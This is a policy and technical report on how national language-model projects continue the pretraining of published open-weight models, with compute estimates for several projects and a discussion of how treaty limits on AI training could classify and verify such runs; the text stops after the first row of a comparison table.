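# Continued Pretraining of Open-Weight Models in National Language Model Projects, and Its Status Under Limits on AI Training

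## Background: open-weight models, national language models and limits on training

Continued pretraining is the further training of an existing language model on a large body of new text. Governments and the laboratories they fund use it to build national language models. They download a model that a company such as Meta or Alibaba has published, train it further on text in their own languages, and release the result under a new name. This costs a small fraction of training a comparable model from scratch, so countries with modest budgets can afford it.

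Any international agreement that would limit AI training would have to specify whether continued pretraining counts as training or as adaptation, and the practice resembles both. Teaching an open-weight model to write good Burmese seems like the sort of local adaptation that drafters might well want to leave unrestricted. But it involves running an enormous quantity of text through the model, using the same procedure that built it.

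### How developers make and share a language model

A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple processing units. The strength of each connection between units is stored as a number. These numbers are the model's weights, also called parameters in this report. A mid-sized model has about 70 billion of them. The model takes in and produces text as tokens, each a word or part of a word.

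Training sets a model's weights. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the network predicts the next token in a stretch of text, and an algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more likely. Meta's Llama 3 was pretrained on 15.6 trillion tokens, according to figures compiled for governments considering such projects in *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026). Training from scratch starts with random weights. For large models, it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

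Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue almost any text plausibly but does not yet follow instructions well. Fine-tuning is shorter training on selected examples, meant to change how the model behaves, including how well it follows instructions, or to fit it to a task. Continued pretraining, like the original pretraining, trains the model to predict the next token in large amounts of raw text, but it starts from the base model's weights instead of random ones. Policy writing often uses "fine-tuning" for both, which hides a large difference in scale.

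Researchers measure the size of a training run by counting its floating-point operations (FLOP), which are individual steps of arithmetic. The count grows with the number of weights and the number of tokens.

A model is open-weight if its developer publishes the weights, so that anyone can download them, run them and train them further, instead of keeping them on its own servers and selling access. According to an OECD count given in *Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models*, open-weight models made up more than half of all commercially available foundation models (general models that others build on) in 2025. Publication is irreversible because nobody can recall the copies that others have downloaded. Lu and colleagues point out that most models marketed as "open-source" are only open-weight, and that their developers don't disclose the training data and much of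 the training process. A country that builds on such a model, and any inspector who later checks the country's work, therefore starts from weights whose full history only the original developer knows.

### Why governments want models of their own

The plainest reason is that models do worse in languages that are rare in their training data. *Large language models as attributes of statehood* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) describes how English has far more of the corpora and dictionaries that developers use than most other languages do. It also describes how some European states are now paying to catch up: Estonia spends close to €1 million a year on language resources, Lithuania almost €10 million, and in 2022 Spain allocated €1 billion over five years. Even widely spoken languages can lack text. *‘Sovereign AI’ is really about having a choice* (Gordon, 2026) counts Indonesian, which has more than 200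 million speakers, as "low-resource", along with Korean and Cantonese, because these languages lack the large bodies of text that exist for English and Mandarin.

Control is the other large motive. A ministry that sends citizens' records to a foreign company's servers may be putting them under foreign law. The company can also raise its prices, change how the model behaves, or suspend the service. Lu and colleagues add a concern about values, since a model's answers about national history also frame that history. Gordon finds that Europeans talk mostly about keeping data at home, governments in the Gulf and much of Asia about building a local industry, and smaller economies about being cut off. The founder of Votee AI, a Hong Kong company with a Cantonese model, told Gordon that he did not want to be "tethered to anybody else who can turn it off." Kayser-Bril reports that in January 2026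 Serbia's head of e-government presented a planned national model as an instrument of "state sovereignty."

Singapore's case is a little different. According to *Buy versus Build an LLM*, which some of the developers of its SEA-LION models for Southeast Asian languages helped to write, the main motive was to learn how to train large models, and concern about sending sensitive material to foreign services came second. A limit on training would make that main aim harder to pursue, because it would restrict the large-scale training that Singapore wants to practise. A government that only wants a model with good Khmer could use any permitted method that works.

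### Why many projects start from foreign weights

SEA-LION also shows why a government might give up training from scratch after trying it. The team trained its first version from scratch in 2023, at 3 and 7 billion parameters, partly because the licence of the original LLaMA forbade commercial use. By the time of the second version, developers had released better models under looser licences, and the leading companies were using more text and computation than a government team, restricted to data it could legally use, could match. The published models still had thin coverage of Khmer, Burmese and Lao, so the team continued their pretraining on regional text, first at 8 billion parameters and then, in the third version, at 70 billion. The fourth version dropped to 27 billion because users in the region found large models too expensive to run.

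Continued pretraining takes far less computing than training from scratch. Switzerland trained its 70-billion-parameter Apertus from scratch on about 15 trillion tokens, and Lu and colleagues put the computing used at roughly 6 million GPU hours (one GPU hour is one AI chip working for an hour). They give about 76,000 GPU hours for the 70-billion-parameter SEA-LION, which had 200 billion tokens of continued pretraining. The ratio of nearly 80 is approximate, because the chips were not all of the same type and published figures often leave out failed and experimental runs, but no plausible correction would close the gap. Switzerland could train from scratch because it had just switched on a public supercomputer with 11,000 suitable chips, and it did so partly to show that a large model could respect the rights of data owners from the start.

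SEA-LION's developers used 76,000 GPU hours to produce a 70-billion-parameter model, starting from a Llama model. Lu and colleagues estimate that Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 took about 6.4 million GPU hours. By that estimate, the Singaporean team added a little over 1 percent to the GPU hours Meta had already used. Much of the dispute about these projects is over whether a rule should count only the added training or the total.

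### How many projects there are, and what they build on

The most detailed public count is the *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It includes a project if a government backs it materially, treats domestic AI capacity as a national interest, and puts real resources into chips, models or data. The minimum for a model project with a published budget is only $250,000. The index excludes the United States and China, and any project that predates December 2022.

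The total rose from one project in January 2023 to 184 projects in 67 countries by the middle of 2026, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (20 August 2026). Most of them are data centres and other infrastructure. Model projects make up 32 percent in CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, the index's public page, and only 25 of these name the model they started from. Meta's Llama appears in 14 of them. France's Mistral and Google's Gemma tie for second place in the August analysis. Alibaba's Qwen appears in five countries: Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates.

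Projects that train from scratch have become more common. CNAS put them at about 40 percent of all model projects in August, a new high, and attributed the rise to governments' fear of losing access to foreign suppliers. The index page lists 21 such projects as of June, out of roughly 63 model projects, or about a third. The two figures presumably use different denominators, so the evidence only supports a range of a third to two-fifths. Most of these models are small. About two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

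An earlier snapshot of the index gives more information about how the models were built. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Chavez, 2026), by one of the index's three creators, analyses the data from January 2026, when the index held 139 projects, 50 of them language models. Forty of the 50 disclosed how they were built. Seventeen trained from scratch, 19 started from an existing open-weight model, and 4 did both. So 23 of the 40 relied at least partly on published weights, a smaller majority than descriptions of national models as rebranded versions of Llama would suggest. A separate count by the research firm Counterpoint, summarised in Middle East AI News' *Falcon H1 tops new global sovereign AI index*, found a similar share, with 56 percent of the national models it covered adapted from existing ones.

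Neither count isolates continued pretraining. The CNAS method has a label for it, "Continued pretraining + fine-tuned", but a project whose developers also describe reinforcement learning (training by reward) gets a different label that comes earlier in the list. CNAS's own commentary mostly calls all of these models fine-tuned. The index's headline figures therefore don't show how many countries a ban on continued pretraining would affect. Finding out would require checking the projects one at a time.

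Chavez found that 43 of the 50 language-model projects had released their weights in some form or promised to. Others can therefore build on national models, and a model's chain of descent may run through several countries. Chavez also found that the supply of new weights from leading developers may be shrinking. Meta's AI chief said that the company's new Muse Spark model was not suitable for open release in its current form, after an internal review found high chemical and biological risk before safeguards, and Alibaba has signalled a more closed approach to Qwen. If governments cannot get good new weights, some will continue training the old ones and others will start from scratch, which uses far more computation.

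### Why proposed limits count computation

People who want to limit AI training are mostly worried about what very capable models could do, but a rule that limits capability itself can come too late. Belfield (2025) observes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that developers often discover what a model can do only after they have trained it, and sometimes only after they have deployed it. By then someone may have stolen the weights or used them to do harm, and if the developer has published them, no regulator can get them back.

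By contrast, a developer can estimate the computation for a training run before it begins, and the run needs hardware that outsiders can look for. Advanced AI chips are expensive, and a handful of firms control the key steps in making them. Many of the proposals therefore use a compute threshold, which *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) defines as a quantity of computation above which a violation becomes possible. The most detailed example is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in California.

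Computation is only a rough proxy for danger, however. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), training thresholds work only if advanced models require large, monitored clusters of chips and models trained below the threshold are harmless. Better algorithms weaken the second condition, because a given amount of computation yields a more capable model each year. Reusing existing models weakens it too. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists reuse among the ways to obtain comparable abilities while staying under a threshold, and states that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the computation used for pretraining.

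National projects rely on this saving. No one thinks that improving a model's Lao makes it dangerous, but a rule that counts only new computation treats 76,000 GPU hours of training on Lao and Khmer text the same as 76,000 hours spent making a model better at breaking into computer systems. If the rule instead counts all training since the weights were random, it treats a small language project as though its government had trained Llama.

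No international agreement of this kind is in force, and Scher and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that the political will for one did not yet exist. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since called on the United States and China to pace AI development, according to Forlini's *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). The two governments have reached two much narrower agreements, neither of which restricts training. In September 2026 they settled on a channel for talks on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In November the US Treasury secretary announced an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

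For a project like SEA-LION, an agreement would first have to settle whether further training of a published model counts as adaptation or as a new training run. The answer depends partly on how much compute these projects use, in FLOP, relative to the proposed thresholds. Permission would also be of little use unless inspectors could check it. If a government declared that it had further trained a published model on Khmer text, they would need to be able to tell whether it had instead done a much larger run or used a different model.

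## How continued pretraining works and where it differs from fine-tuning

Continued pretraining repeats the next-token training that built the base model. Each step adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that is high when the network gave the actual next token a low probability. For a text of T tokens, x₁ to x_T, the loss is

L(θ) = −(1/T) Σ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where θ stands for the weights and the sum runs over all the tokens. From-scratch training minimises the same quantity. But a downloaded model, unlike a random network, already has abilities, and careless training can destroy some of them in its first few steps. Much of the procedure exists to prevent this.

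Two projects have documented their work in unusual detail, and both started from Meta's Llama 3.1. *EstLLM* (Dorkin, Purason and colleagues, 2026) describes adapting the 8-billion-parameter model to Estonian. *Continued Pretraining* (Zosa, Luoma and colleagues, 2025), a practical guide published by the chipmaker AMD, describes how the Poro 2 project made Finnish versions of the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter models. Both teams used LUMI, a public supercomputer in Finland.

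### Choosing a base and adapting its tokenizer

A base model that starts out weaker in a language can end up stronger after continued pretraining. Dorkin and colleagues adapted both Llama 3.1 8B and Apertus 8B to Estonian. Apertus 8B is the smaller version of the Swiss model, whose developers gave about 40 percent of the training data to languages other than English. Before adaptation, Apertus averaged 63.6 percent on eight Estonian benchmarks and Llama averaged 54.0. Afterward, Llama averaged 69.5 and Apertus 68.0, and Estonian speakers who compared the finished chat models preferred the one based on Llama. Zosa and colleagues likewise found that a base model's ability in English was the best predictor of its eventual ability in Finnish. These findings come from a handful of fairly small models and may not hold for much larger ones. If they do, a government that needs a model for a small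 language has good reason to want the strongest open-weight model it can get, even one whose developer hardly considered that language.

Developers next decide what to do about the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A tokenizer designed mainly for English tends to split Finnish or German words into many tokens. Developers measure this by fertility, the average number of tokens per word. When fertility is high, the same text takes more computation to process, in both training and use, and less text fits into the model's context window. A team can keep the tokenizer as it is, as the Finnish team did, add tokens to its vocabulary, or replace the vocabulary altogether.

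Each token has an embedding, a row of a few thousand numbers that the network's layers take as input. A new token has no row yet. If the developer fills the row with random numbers, the layers receive noise, and training may start to change good weights in response. Developers usually derive the new row from existing ones instead, for example by averaging the embeddings of the fragments that the new token replaces.

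Hoffmann, John and colleagues (2025), in *Llama-GENBA-10B*, built a German, English and Bavarian model on Llama 3.1 8B and extended Llama's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. In their tests, fertility (the average number of tokens per word) was 1.90 with 10 percent more tokens, 1.84 with 20 percent and 1.82 with 30 percent. They chose 20 percent because a larger vocabulary needs more memory and computation, and going to 30 percent lowered fertility by only 0.02.

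### Replay, and what a model forgets without it

Training a model only on a new language can make it forget things it learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The standard protection is replay, in which the developer mixes in text similar to the base model's original training data, usually English, code and mathematics.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, 2025) shows that leaving English out of the training data can hurt a model's performance in the new language. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B on Basque twice, once on Basque alone and once with 20 percent English. Judging by perplexity, a measure derived from the loss on which lower is better, the two models learned Basque about equally well, at 3.58 and 3.35. But on multiple-choice tests in Basque, the model trained with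 English scored 34.1 percent, while the one trained on Basque alone scored 28.9 percent, barely above the original model's 27.4 percent.

The Basque-only model had lost much of its general ability to pick up a task from examples, which it needed to answer the exam questions. The researchers also tested the models on puzzles without any language, such as lists of numbers followed by the largest one, from which a model has to infer the rule. The base model solved 44.7 percent. The Basque-only run fell almost to zero within the first few steps and recovered only to 20.1 percent, while the mixed run ended at 43.4 percent. A team could not have detected this drop from the training loss alone.

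Elhady and colleagues traced the damage to the start of the run. After 1,000 of the 10,000 steps, the Basque-only weights had moved 15 times as far from the base as the mixed ones. They had moved further in the first ten steps than the mixed weights did in the whole run. Including English text in only the first tenth of the steps prevented most of the harm in Basque. The effect was much smaller with Llama 3.1 8B, which was already better at Basque. Leaving out English lowered its Basque test score by less than one point. The Basque-only and mixed runs had the same number of steps but moved the weights very different distances, so for anyone inspecting such a model later, the distance between its weights and its base is a poor guide to how much training took place.

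Dorkin and colleagues had to guess at a suitable replay mixture because Meta does not publish Llama's training data. They first trained on 12 billion tokens, of which 58 percent were English and only 5 percent Estonian. The main mixture of 35.7 billion tokens contained 8.6 billion tokens of Estonian, 6.9 billion of English, 3.3 billion of code, 9.5 billion of mathematics and 7.4 billion of web documents with added instructions. Less than a fifth of the run's 47.9 billion tokens were Estonian. The team also trained a version on Estonian alone for comparison.

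| Model | Estonian tests (%) | English tests (%) | Translation into Estonian (BLEU) | Translation into English (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, unchanged | 54.0 | 76.9 | 13.5 | 33.7 |
| After the full mixture | 69.5 | 75.4 | 28.1 | 36.8 |
| After Estonian text only | 64.1 | 67.0 | 34.3 | 18.1 |

BLEU measures overlap with a human translation, and higher is better. With the full mixture, the model gained 15.5 points in Estonian and lost 1.5 in English. The Estonian-only model lost almost 10 points in English and was also worse in Estonian, although it was the best at translating into Estonian. Its reasoning declined most. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems in English, the chat version of the Estonian-only model solved 48.7 percent, compared with 77.3 percent for the full-mixture version and 77.1 percent for Meta's own chat model.

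The researchers acknowledge that the Estonian-only run was also much shorter, so part of the gap may come from the amount of training rather than its content. Estonian speakers who compared the two chat models' answers had no significant overall preference.

The Finnish experiments isolate the effect of mathematics data more cleanly. Zosa and colleagues began with 50 billion tokens, of which 70 percent were Finnish, 25 percent English, 4 percent code and 1 percent paired translations. Finnish scores for the 8-billion-parameter model rose by about 6 points, but English scores fell by about 10, with the largest drop in mathematics. The team then replaced the code with mathematics and left the rest of the mixture unchanged. The model kept most of its mathematical ability in English and improved in Finnish mathematics, even though the added material was mainly English. The 70-billion-parameter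 model lost much less when trained without mathematics, which suggests that a poor mixture harms larger models less.

The team trained the final models on 165 billion tokens, of which 30 percent were Finnish, 30 percent English, 30 percent code and 10 percent mathematics. The 8-billion-parameter model gained about 11 points in Finnish and lost about one in English outside mathematics. The guide's results also show its English GSM8K score dropping from 78 to 55, even though the mixture included mathematics. That drop is probably overstated, because the 78 is close to what Dorkin and colleagues measured for Meta's chat model and may not be the base model's score. The experiment with the 4 percent is better evidence. Both Finnish models got worse at writing code.

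An honest language project may therefore train mostly on material outside its target language. English, code, mathematics and similar material made up 70% of the Finnish mixture and 80% of the Estonian one. A developer would also use such material to make a model more capable in general, so an inspector could not treat a large share of English mathematics as a sign that a declared language project had another purpose.

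### Raising the learning rate again

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. Developers normally lower it towards zero at the end of pretraining so that the model can settle. Continuing at that final rate would teach the model very little, but jumping to a high rate would disturb the weights when the unfamiliar text is already causing large changes. Teams therefore raise the rate gradually, in a stage called warm-up, and then lower it again.

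The right peak learning rate has to be found by experiment, and two successful runs on the same base model used peaks that differed by a factor of six. For their 8-billion-parameter model, Zosa and colleagues chose 0.0003, the highest value they had tried and the one that gave the best scores. They raised the rate to that peak over the first 5 percent of the run and then lowered it almost to zero. Dorkin and colleagues tested three lower values and settled on 0.00005. They raised the rate over about the first quarter of the steps, held it there, and lowered it over the last quarter.

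### Teaching the model to follow instructions

A model is still a base model after continued pretraining, so developers then apply supervised fine-tuning, which trains it on pairs of instructions and good answers. The Estonian team used 766,000 pairs, mostly in English, and the Finnish team used 1.4 million examples, split about evenly between Finnish and English. Both teams then did a short round of preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

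Supervised fine-tuning and preference training take much less compute than the continued pretraining that precedes them. The Estonian model needed 10,592 GPU hours of continued pretraining on LUMI, 240 of supervised fine-tuning and 26 of preference training. The whole research project, including trials, used about 100,000 GPU hours.

Fine-tuning alone did not bring the model back to the level of Meta's chat version in English. Dorkin and colleagues closed much of the gap by arithmetic. Meta publishes Llama 3.1 8B both as a base model and as a chat model, so the team subtracted one set of weights from the other and added half of the difference to their own:

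θ_new = θ_Estonian + 0.5 × (θ_chat − θ_base)

The English average rose from 63.3 to 66.5, compared with 68.8 for Meta's chat model, and the Estonian average rose from 57.6 to 63.9. The researchers do not know why the operation helped so much in Estonian, a language in which Meta's chat model performs poorly. The operation takes almost no computation, but it gives the Estonian model some benefit from Meta's instruction training, which a count of the computation used in Estonia would not reflect.

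### A definition, and how it separates the methods

As a first attempt at an exact definition, continued pretraining is training that starts from the weights of a pretrained model, minimises next-token loss on billions of tokens or more of mostly raw text, and changes all or most of the weights. Each condition is meant to exclude some other method.

| Method | Starting weights | Objective | Data volume | Share of parameters trained |
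|---|---|---|---|---|
| From-scratch training | Random | Predict the next token in raw text | Usually trillions of tokens | All |
| Continued pretraining | A pretrained model | Predict the next token in raw text | Billions to trillions of tokens | All or most |
| Supervised fine-tuning | A base model | Predict the next token in example answers | Thousands to millions of examples | Usually all |
| Low-rank adapters | A pretrained model, kept frozen | Any | Any, usually small | Often 1 percent or less |
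| Reinforcement learning | Usually a fine-tuned model | Earn a high reward for its own outputs | Prompts; the model writes the rest | Often all |
| Distillation | Random or pretrained | Match the outputs of another model | Any | Usually all |

Continued pretraining differs from training from scratch only in its starting weights. It is harder to distinguish from supervised fine-tuning, which uses the same loss, normally computed only over the answers. The two differ in the kind of text and above all in the amount. *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports 6 trillion tokens of continued pretraining and 1 billion of supervised fine-tuning for a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek specialised in programming. The gap is narrower in small projects. The Basque runs used roughly 10 billion tokens each, and the Estonian team included 7.4 billion tokens of instruction material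 in its pretraining mixture. A rule that treats the two methods differently would have to set a threshold in tokens, and there is no technical basis for choosing a particular number.

A low-rank adapter leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the thin matrices are 16 numbers wide, the developer trains 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 0.8 percent as many. A team can train an adapter on a large corpus with the ordinary next-token objective. When Elhady and colleagues did this with Basque text, the weights moved very little and the model kept its ability to learn from examples, but it barely improved on the Basque tests. An adapter that limits weight changes enough to prevent forgetting may also prevent the model from learning much.

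Reinforcement learning differs from continued pretraining in its objective. The model produces its own attempts at a task, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Developers often update all of the model's parameters in reinforcement learning, so the share updated does not distinguish the two methods.

Distillation in the strict sense trains a model to reproduce another model's probabilities for each next token. In a looser sense it includes training on text that another model wrote, so continued pretraining on such text also counts as distillation. The English portion of the Estonian mixture, for example, came from Cosmopedia, a collection of synthetic textbooks and articles that the French model Mixtral generated, and the training algorithm processed it like any other text.

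### Three hard cases

Suppose a team replaces the tokenizer, gives the model new embeddings and trains only those. In Llama 3.1 8B, the embeddings and the matching output weights make up about 13 percent of all weights, so this would fail the requirement that most of the weights change. Yet it is clearly a continuation of Llama's training, since the other 87 percent are Llama's. It also still needs most of the usual computation. Roughly a third of the computation in training passes the text forward through the network, another third carries the error signal back, and the last third works out the changes to the weights. Freezing most of the weights saves, at best, most of that last third. If a team instead kept the embeddings and filled all the layers with random numbers, it would effectively be training from scratch. South Korea had to make a similar distinction when it judged its own national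 models.

Developers can also enlarge the network before they train it. Hoffmann and colleagues inserted eight new layers among the 32 of Llama 3.1 8B, froze the original layers and trained on 164 billion tokens. About a fifth of the finished model's 10 billion parameters are new. The team set the outputs of the new layers to zero at the start, so the enlarged network initially behaved as Llama did. A related method copies part of each layer several times to make a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only a few of the copies. Making eight copies of the relevant parts of Llama 3.1 8B would produce a model of about 47 billion parameters, in which only the small component that chooses between the copies would start with random weights.

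These cases suggest dropping the share of parameters from the definition. A better test is whether the model starts with the base model's abilities, which the loss before the first training step indicates fairly well. A network with random weights spreads its probability almost evenly, so its perplexity is about the size of its vocabulary, which is 32,000 for Llama 2. Llama 2 7B had a perplexity of 23.6 on Basque when Elhady and colleagues began training it on the language. An enlarged copy starts at the same perplexity as its base. A model with randomly filled new embeddings might start near the perplexity of a random network, but it should recover far faster than a new network could learn.

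In the third case, the new tokens outnumber the original ones. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 is a clear example. Zhu and colleagues took a version of the general model DeepSeek-V2 saved after 4.2 trillion tokens and trained it on 6 trillion more, 60 percent of them code. The new training therefore supplied 59 percent of the total tokens. This is still continued pretraining by its starting weights, objective and volume, and DeepSeek called it that. But "adaptation" would be a misleading description of where the model's abilities came from.

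Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, comes close to the same point on a larger scale. In its announcement on the Kimi website, Moonshot describes "continued pretraining" on about 15 trillion mixed visual and text tokens. The technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), confirms the figure and adds that this joint training started from a version of Kimi K2 saved near the end of its pretraining. Kimi K2 itself had trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, so the continued pretraining used roughly as many tokens as the original. The run was 75 times as long as the 200-billion-token run behind Singapore's 70-billion-parameter SEA-LION.

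Kimi K2.5 is a mixture of experts with 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. At the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, training on the 15 trillion tokens took about 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is a little under half the same estimate for training Switzerland's Apertus 70B from scratch.

DeepSeek and Moonshot had the advantage of being able to start from an unfinished version of their own model, saved before its training ended. Other developers, including those in national projects, normally have only the finished weights. The starting point affects how well continued pretraining works, but it does not limit how many tokens a developer can add.

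### No natural upper limit

Cursor, an American company that makes programming software, in turn continued the pretraining of the published Kimi K2.5 model on a mixture dominated by code, then applied large-scale reinforcement learning. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that loss on the company's own code kept falling throughout the continued pretraining, roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the amount of training. On such a curve, each further improvement takes more training than the last, but training never stops helping. The team also tested three amounts of continued pretraining on a smaller Qwen model, and a lower loss at the end of this stage predicted better results after the same reinforcement learning.

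Every developer in a chain like this can truthfully say that it continued pretraining an existing model. If each one added as much computation as all its predecessors combined, the total would double at each step and reach about a thousand times the original after ten steps. A rule that permitted continued pretraining without limiting the amount of computation would permit the entire chain.

After enough tokens, continued pretraining may become a less efficient use of computation than training from scratch. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) compared 2-billion-parameter models trained on a single language, starting either from random weights or from a multilingual base model. The models that started from a base were ahead at first, but those trained from scratch overtook them after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Larger models took more tokens to reach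 this crossover. The result applies to one kind of base, trained on a very broad mixture of languages, and a stronger base would presumably keep its lead for longer. A developer can still continue training past the crossover, and one who wanted to present a large run as an adaptation might accept the loss of efficiency.

Text is the tighter constraint for national projects. The Estonian team had 8.6 billion usable tokens of Estonian. A second pass over them raised its Estonian average only from 69.5 to 70.2, and a third raised it to 70.4. Zosa and colleagues could choose between Finnish collections of 44 to 61 billion tokens. They also found no reliable gain from repetition, and English scores declined. But this shortage limits only the local-language part of the mixture. The Finnish team drew its English replay text from a collection of 1.3 trillion tokens, and a project that wanted to train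 longer could use more of it.

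## How much computation national projects use

Two numbers are enough to estimate the computation in a training run, and most national projects publish both. The usual formula is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the computation in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes during training, including repeats.

The 6 comes from two operations per parameter in each of the three parts of a training step. In the forward pass, the network multiplies an incoming signal by the parameter and adds the product to a running sum. Carrying the error signal back takes two more operations, and calculating the change to the parameter takes another two. Running a finished model takes only the first two operations.

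The formula is the same whatever weights a run starts from, so for models of the same size, training on a token of Khmer takes as much computation in continued pretraining as in training from scratch. National projects that continue pretraining a published model save computation only because they train on fewer tokens.

For a mixture-of-experts model, N should include only the active parameters. The Upstage Solar Team's *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean and English model with 102.6 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active for each token, pretrained on about 19.7 trillion tokens. The formula therefore gives 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Counting all the parameters would overestimate the computation more than eightfold, at 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

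### LatamGPT, worked through

Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence coordinates LatamGPT, a Spanish and Portuguese model that continues the training of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. Omar Florez, who leads its pretraining, set out the calculation in conference slides, NTT DATA's *Latam GPT* (2026):

6 × (70 × 10⁹ parameters) × (300 × 10⁹ tokens) = 1.26 × 10²³ FLOP

Meta trained Llama 3.1 on more than 15 trillion tokens, according to *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, Microsoft's catalogue entry for the model. The same formula gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the base model, and the research institute Epoch AI uses the same figure. LatamGPT's developers therefore added 2 percent to the computation already used to train the model. Both runs have the same number of parameters, so the percentage is the ratio of 300 billion tokens to 15 trillion.

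Published token counts for LatamGPT differ slightly. A copy of the project's model card on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, gives about 297 billion, while TeleSemana's *Microsoft aportará US$250.000 en créditos de Azure* (2026) gives more than 300 billion. Some accounts give 230 billion words, which fits either figure at about 1.3 tokens per word. The parameter count of Llama 3.1 70B is also rounded, from 70.6 billion, and 6 × 70.6 billion × 297 billion is again 1.26 × 10²³.

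The extra 2 percent of computation did not make the model better overall. *Local Knowledge at a Price*, a researcher's blog post, compares LatamGPT with Llama 3.1 70B. On questions about Latin American food, geography and traditions, LatamGPT answered 39.5 percent correctly and Llama 37.6 percent. On a broad reasoning test in Spanish, LatamGPT scored 45.8 and Llama 61.5. Some of that drop may come from later fine-tuning, because the post tested the finished chat model. But Florez's slides show a fall from 73 to 63 percent on a general-knowledge test as an example of catastrophic forgetting. A rule that added up all the computation behind each model would rank LatamGPT above Llama, although LatamGPT is weaker at most of what the post measured.

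### From operations to chip time

An inspector is more likely to see chips running than a count of operations, so it helps to convert between the two. Every chip has a peak rate, which is how many operations it could do per second if it never waited for data. For Nvidia's H200, the chip in LatamGPT's plans, the peak is about 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, the usual kind for training. Real runs reach only a fraction of the peak, called utilisation, because chips wait for memory and for one another. A utilisation of 40 percent is good for a large model.

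For LatamGPT on 128 H200s:

128 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ = 1.266 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second at peak

1.26 × 10²³ ÷ 1.266 × 10¹⁷ ≈ 995,000 seconds, or 11.5 days

11.5 days ÷ 0.40 ≈ 29 days

The slides give six days for LatamGPT. That would require about 1,900 trillion operations per second from each chip, almost twice the peak. The estimate probably uses a higher rate that Nvidia also advertises, 1,979 trillion, which applies only when half the weights in every small group are zero. Ordinary pretraining doesn't meet that condition. Dividing the total number of operations by the higher rate, with no allowance for time the chips spend waiting, gives 5.8 days for LatamGPT and 38 days for a hypothetical from-scratch run on 2 trillion tokens, which the slides put at 39.

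The slides price the continued pretraining at $360,000, which supports the longer estimate. Six days on 128 chips is about 18,400 chip hours, which would mean a price of nearly $20 per chip hour. Twenty-nine days is about 88,500 chip hours, or roughly $4 per chip hour, which is much closer to what such chips rent for. The error matters for verification because if a government declared a six-day run in good faith and inspectors then saw the chips working for a month, they would suspect a run nearly five times as large as the one declared.

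Singapore's figures can be checked against actual chip hours. AI Singapore's *Llama-SEA-LION-v3-70B* reports 200 hours on 64 H200s, then 495 hours on 128 H100s, which have the same peak rate. At that rate, the 76,160 chip hours would have supplied 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP. The formula gives 8.4 × 10²² FLOP for 200 billion tokens, so utilisation was about 31 percent. The token count is also consistent with the length of the run, which took 47,684 steps of 512 text sequences each. At 8,192 tokens per sequence, a common length, that comes to 200 billion.

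A similar check supports the figures reported for the largest continued-pretraining run by a company selling "sovereign AI". Domyn, a private Italian firm, built Colosseum 355B for banks and public administrations. NVIDIA's *Continued Pretraining of State-of-the-Art LLMs for Sovereign AI and Regulated Industries* puts the added training at about 2.5 trillion tokens, on top of 8 trillion for the base model. For a model with 355 billion parameters, the added training comes to 5.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Domyn's engineers started at 25 percent utilisation, raised it to 40 percent by rearranging how the chips shared the work, and ended at 37 percent after enlarging the model. NVIDIA reports they finished within two months. Sixty days on 2,880 H100s at 33 to 37 percent utilisation would supply between 4.9 and 5.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

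The estimate for Colosseum is slightly high, because part of the training run came before the model was enlarged. Nvidia doesn't name the base model, but that model's 4,096-token context, 8 trillion training tokens and apparent 96 layers all match Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B. If that is the base model, the estimate is at most about 4 percent too high.

### Twelve projects compared

The table shows the formula's results for nine continued-pretraining runs and three from-scratch runs. For Solar Open, the fourth column gives the number of active parameters. The last column gives the new computation divided by the base model's computation.

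| Model | Who backs it | Base model | Parameters (billions) | Tokens in the run (billions) | FLOP | Share of base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latxa 70B (Basque) | Public | Llama 3.1 70B | 70 | 4.2 per pass | 1.8 × 10²¹ per pass | 0.03% |
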